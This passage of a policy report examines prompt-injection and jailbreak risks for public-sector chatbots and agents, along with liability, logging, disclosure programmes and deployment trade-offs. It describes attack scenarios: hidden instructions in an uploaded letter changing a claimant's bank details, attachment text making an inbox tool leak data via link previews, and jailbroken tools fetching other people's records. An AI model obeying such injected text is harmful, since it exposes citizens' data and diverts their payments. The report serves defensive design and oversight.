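Some people in the Government Digital Service's (GDS) pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff within the same interface. This could keep the model away from personal records, because only the adviser would need to open them. But if the chatbot writes a summary for the adviser, an attacker could try to make the chatbot write that the user has already proved their identity. The adviser would need to treat the summary as the user's own claim and check it.

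GDS is also experimenting with agents, which would use AI to complete tasks for users. In a partnership with the UK government, Anthropic engineers are working with GDS on an assistant for GOV.UK that will focus on job seekers at first. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that the assistant will offer career advice and help people find training, and that users will control their data and can opt out.

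An agent acts through tools, which are programs the model can call to look up or change information. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into misusing its special privileges.

Suppose a benefits chatbot has a tool that retrieves a claimant's record. If the model supplies the claimant's National Insurance number, an attacker who jailbreaks the model can make it enter someone else's. If ordinary software takes the identity from the user's sign-in, the same jailbreak retrieves only the attacker's own record. David C recommends safeguards like this because they limit what the system can do even when the model is following an attacker's instructions.

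Checking who has signed in doesn't stop an attack hidden in a document. Suppose an honest user uploads a stranger's letter containing hidden instructions to change the bank account that receives the user's benefits. The identity check passes because the right person has signed in. David C recommends a rule that emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger has no right to change the user's bank details, so the model shouldn't be able to change them while reading the letter. The rule makes an agent less useful, because the agent couldn't read a landlord's letter and then update the rent on a housing claim without a separate step.

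The UK Government also says a person must review a model's action before it sends an email or changes a record. In a service for the public, that person might be the user. A user could spot the wrong bank account, as long as ordinary software displays the actual change and not the model's description of it. But a user making a fraudulent claim would approve the change, so the department would still have to check claims as it does now.

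Even a model that can only read records can leak them. In another of the Playbook's examples, an attacker emails a civil servant whose AI tool searches their inbox. Hidden text in an attachment makes the tool put private information into a web link. The software may then send the information to the attacker's site when it loads a preview of the link, before anyone clicks it. The UK Government rates this attack as unlikely but high-impact.

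### Liability for what a chatbot tells people

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but didn't get it.

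In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The table compares that case with a hypothetical one in which a user tricks a government chatbot into promising a tax refund and then sues for the money.

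| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | User who forced the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a duty of care | Yes, because Moffatt was a customer | Uncertain, because the guidance is free and there is no sale |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant was negligent | Yes, Air Canada took too little care over accuracy | Harder to prove if the public body had tested the chatbot and used guardrails |
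| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Yes | Very unlikely, because the user knew how they had obtained it |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Yes | Unlikely |

A user who forced the answer would struggle most to show that they reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. But someone who has deliberately made a chatbot break its rules has good reason to doubt any promise in its answer.

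The café owner who gets illegal advice after an innocent question is in a position much closer to Moffatt's. So is someone who enters a scammer's prompt without understanding what it does, although the public body could argue that the scammer caused the loss. The position of a person who relied on a published screenshot is less clear, since the chatbot gave its answer to someone else.

GOV.UK Chat's links to its sources may not be a complete defence either. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the right page, and Rivers found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. GDS is in a stronger position because it warns users that answers may be wrong and reminds them to check. The ruling doesn't settle whether such a warning would be enough. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't provide them, so Rivers didn't have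 to decide whether they excluded liability.

The Air Canada case gives governments limited guidance. It doesn't bind British courts, and the duty of care came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools and describes it as covering commercial websites. The UK Government still cites the case in its Playbook as a warning about wrong answers. It also states in *AI Insights* that failing to protect users adequately is a "breach of duty", but courts don't have to accept this official guidance.

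If a jailbreak exposes other people's records, the public body is much less able to defend itself by pointing to the attacker's behaviour. Those people didn't trick the chatbot or rely on its answers, and data protection law requires the body to keep their information secure.

### Limiting the damage

Logs can help public bodies detect jailbreaks and respond to them. The UK Government advises deployers to log every prompt, audit the logs for attacks and block the users responsible. David C would also record the model's tool use, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can give early warning. GDS stores each answer and the LLM responses behind it, and its staff have a separate system for spotting malicious use. If someone publishes a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, the logs can show what the user typed to get it.

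Logs are also a risk, because a year of questions about debt, illness and immigration would be valuable to a thief. GDS screens questions for personal data, encrypts the data and restricts access to authorised members of its AI team.

Usage limits slow down attackers who rely on repeated attempts. An attacker who needed about 1,000 attempts would take 50 days under a limit of 20 questions a day, giving staff time to notice. But an attacker with five accounts would need only 10 days, and a per-person limit is hard to enforce on a site like America.gov that doesn't require an account.

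A staged release limits how many people a failure can affect while the operator is still learning. GDS capped its app test at 2,000 users for four weeks. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that Singapore's government was also testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026 and said the chatbot wouldn't replace helplines or officers. Small trials mostly reveal common problems, so an operator also needs a quick way to withdraw the service when a rare one appears later. The Playbook recommends being able to return to an earlier version.

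Public disclosure gives people some warning that an official chatbot can produce text its operator never intended. The Government Digital Service explained jailbreaking to the public in November 2024, the month its first public pilot began. This makes a later screenshot of such text less surprising to people who saw the explanation, but it doesn't help anyone who sees only the screenshot.

Outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere suitable to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that many developers have no official reporting route, that existing programmes usually require broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves by unpublished criteria. Both have a professional interest in the subject, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

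Their examples involve the companies behind both government chatbots. Anthropic's reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak elsewhere without the company's consent, even after a fix. A participant whose method also worked on GOV.UK Chat might therefore be unable to warn GDS. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such restriction and lets researchers tell other affected developers. Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

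Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreak reports, tell every affected developer and let researchers publish after a limited delay. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, an early version of part of this system, which sends reports to an established centre for coordinating software fixes. A public body also needs its own reporting route, because a developer has no reason to act on a prompt that only gets a tax chatbot to write a limerick. GDS could add a rule to its guardrails or suspend the service without waiting for Anthropic to retrain Claude.

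Public bodies have some influence over jailbreak risk at the procurement stage. The UK Government recommends choosing a more robust model, and FAR.AI's tests found large differences in how hard leading models were to break. The Playbook doesn't set a minimum standard, however. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, though the government intended it to contribute to an international standard with baseline requirements.

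A contract could also set a maximum success rate for a specified set of attacks, including attempts to make the chatbot break the public body's own rules, and require the supplier to report known jailbreaks. The public body would have to repeat the tests for each new model because safeguards rarely transfer fully between model versions or suppliers, as the UK Government notes in *AI Insights*.

### Official guidance compared

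Western Australia takes a different approach from the UK. The WA Government's *Government Public Facing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots (Large Language Models)* focuses on data leaks, inaccuracy and bias, and doesn't mention jailbreaking or prompt injection. It treats a chatbot that answers simple questions about a disease outbreak as high risk because of what people might type into it and what it might tell them. Some of its advice, such as keeping the chatbot's functions simple, would still limit what a jailbreak could do.

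In the United States, the executive order that established America.gov also sets the rules for it. Stan reports that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and gives the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect them.

| Source | Position on public chatbots | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK Government, Playbook | Avoid them on government websites unless the risk of direct prompt injection is acceptable | Logging, blocking attackers, filtering links, human review of actions |
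| David C, NCSC | Don't use an LLM if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk | Fewer privileges, safeguards in ordinary software, monitoring |
| WA Government | Allowed after a mandatory self-assessment | Security checks on outside suppliers, simple functions, access to a person |
| US executive order, as reported by Stan | Creates a central site and connects large services to it | Sign-in through Login.gov, no central records system, no tax filing or intelligence agencies |

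Of the sources here, only the two British ones assume from the start that some attacks will succeed. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The Playbook advises avoiding public chatbots by default, yet it includes GOV.UK Chat as a case study. The two are consistent if GDS has judged the remaining risk acceptable for a chatbot limited to public guidance, but the Playbook gives no test for acceptable risk.

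The American ban on a central records system prevents one database from holding everything, but a single jailbroken chatbot with access to many agencies' separate databases could still expose a great deal. How much a jailbreak can expose depends on which records the model can reach in one conversation.

### Deploying now or waiting

One argument for deploying government chatbots is that many people already ask general AI tools about public services. Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help* describes how these tools often give wrong answers when they can't easily find official guidance. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. Keeping it offline would leave people with worse answers and wouldn't stop anyone from jailbreaking the consumer assistants.

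Waiting for a complete solution could also mean waiting forever, since David C thinks that prompt injection may never have one.

The argument for waiting is that the benefits are still uncertain. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists 45 survey responses for the app study, and these percentages match 33 and 29 of them. With a sample that small, the share of all app users who found the chatbot useful could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. In GDS's earlier research, users found the chatbot a better starting point for exploring a topic than the site's search engine, but only about as fast and easy to use.

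*Generative AI in government* (Marjanovic, 2024) sets out a stricter approach at the Department for Business and Trade. Before using generative AI in a public service, the department would compare the cost and value of the alternatives. It would then ideally run a small trial, randomly assigning people to the chatbot or a comparison group. The trial could show whether the chatbot helps people more than a better search page would, but it would be too small to measure rare jailbreaks.

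The case for deploying is stronger for a chatbot that only restates public guidance. The worst likely results are an embarrassing screenshot or a harmful answer that someone acts on, and GDS can investigate either and suspend the service. Waiting makes more sense for an agent that can change records or payments, because a person could lose their benefits before anyone noticed the attack. Before launching such an agent, a public body can test its tools without the model by sending them the requests an attacker would want to make and checking that ordinary software blocks those requests.
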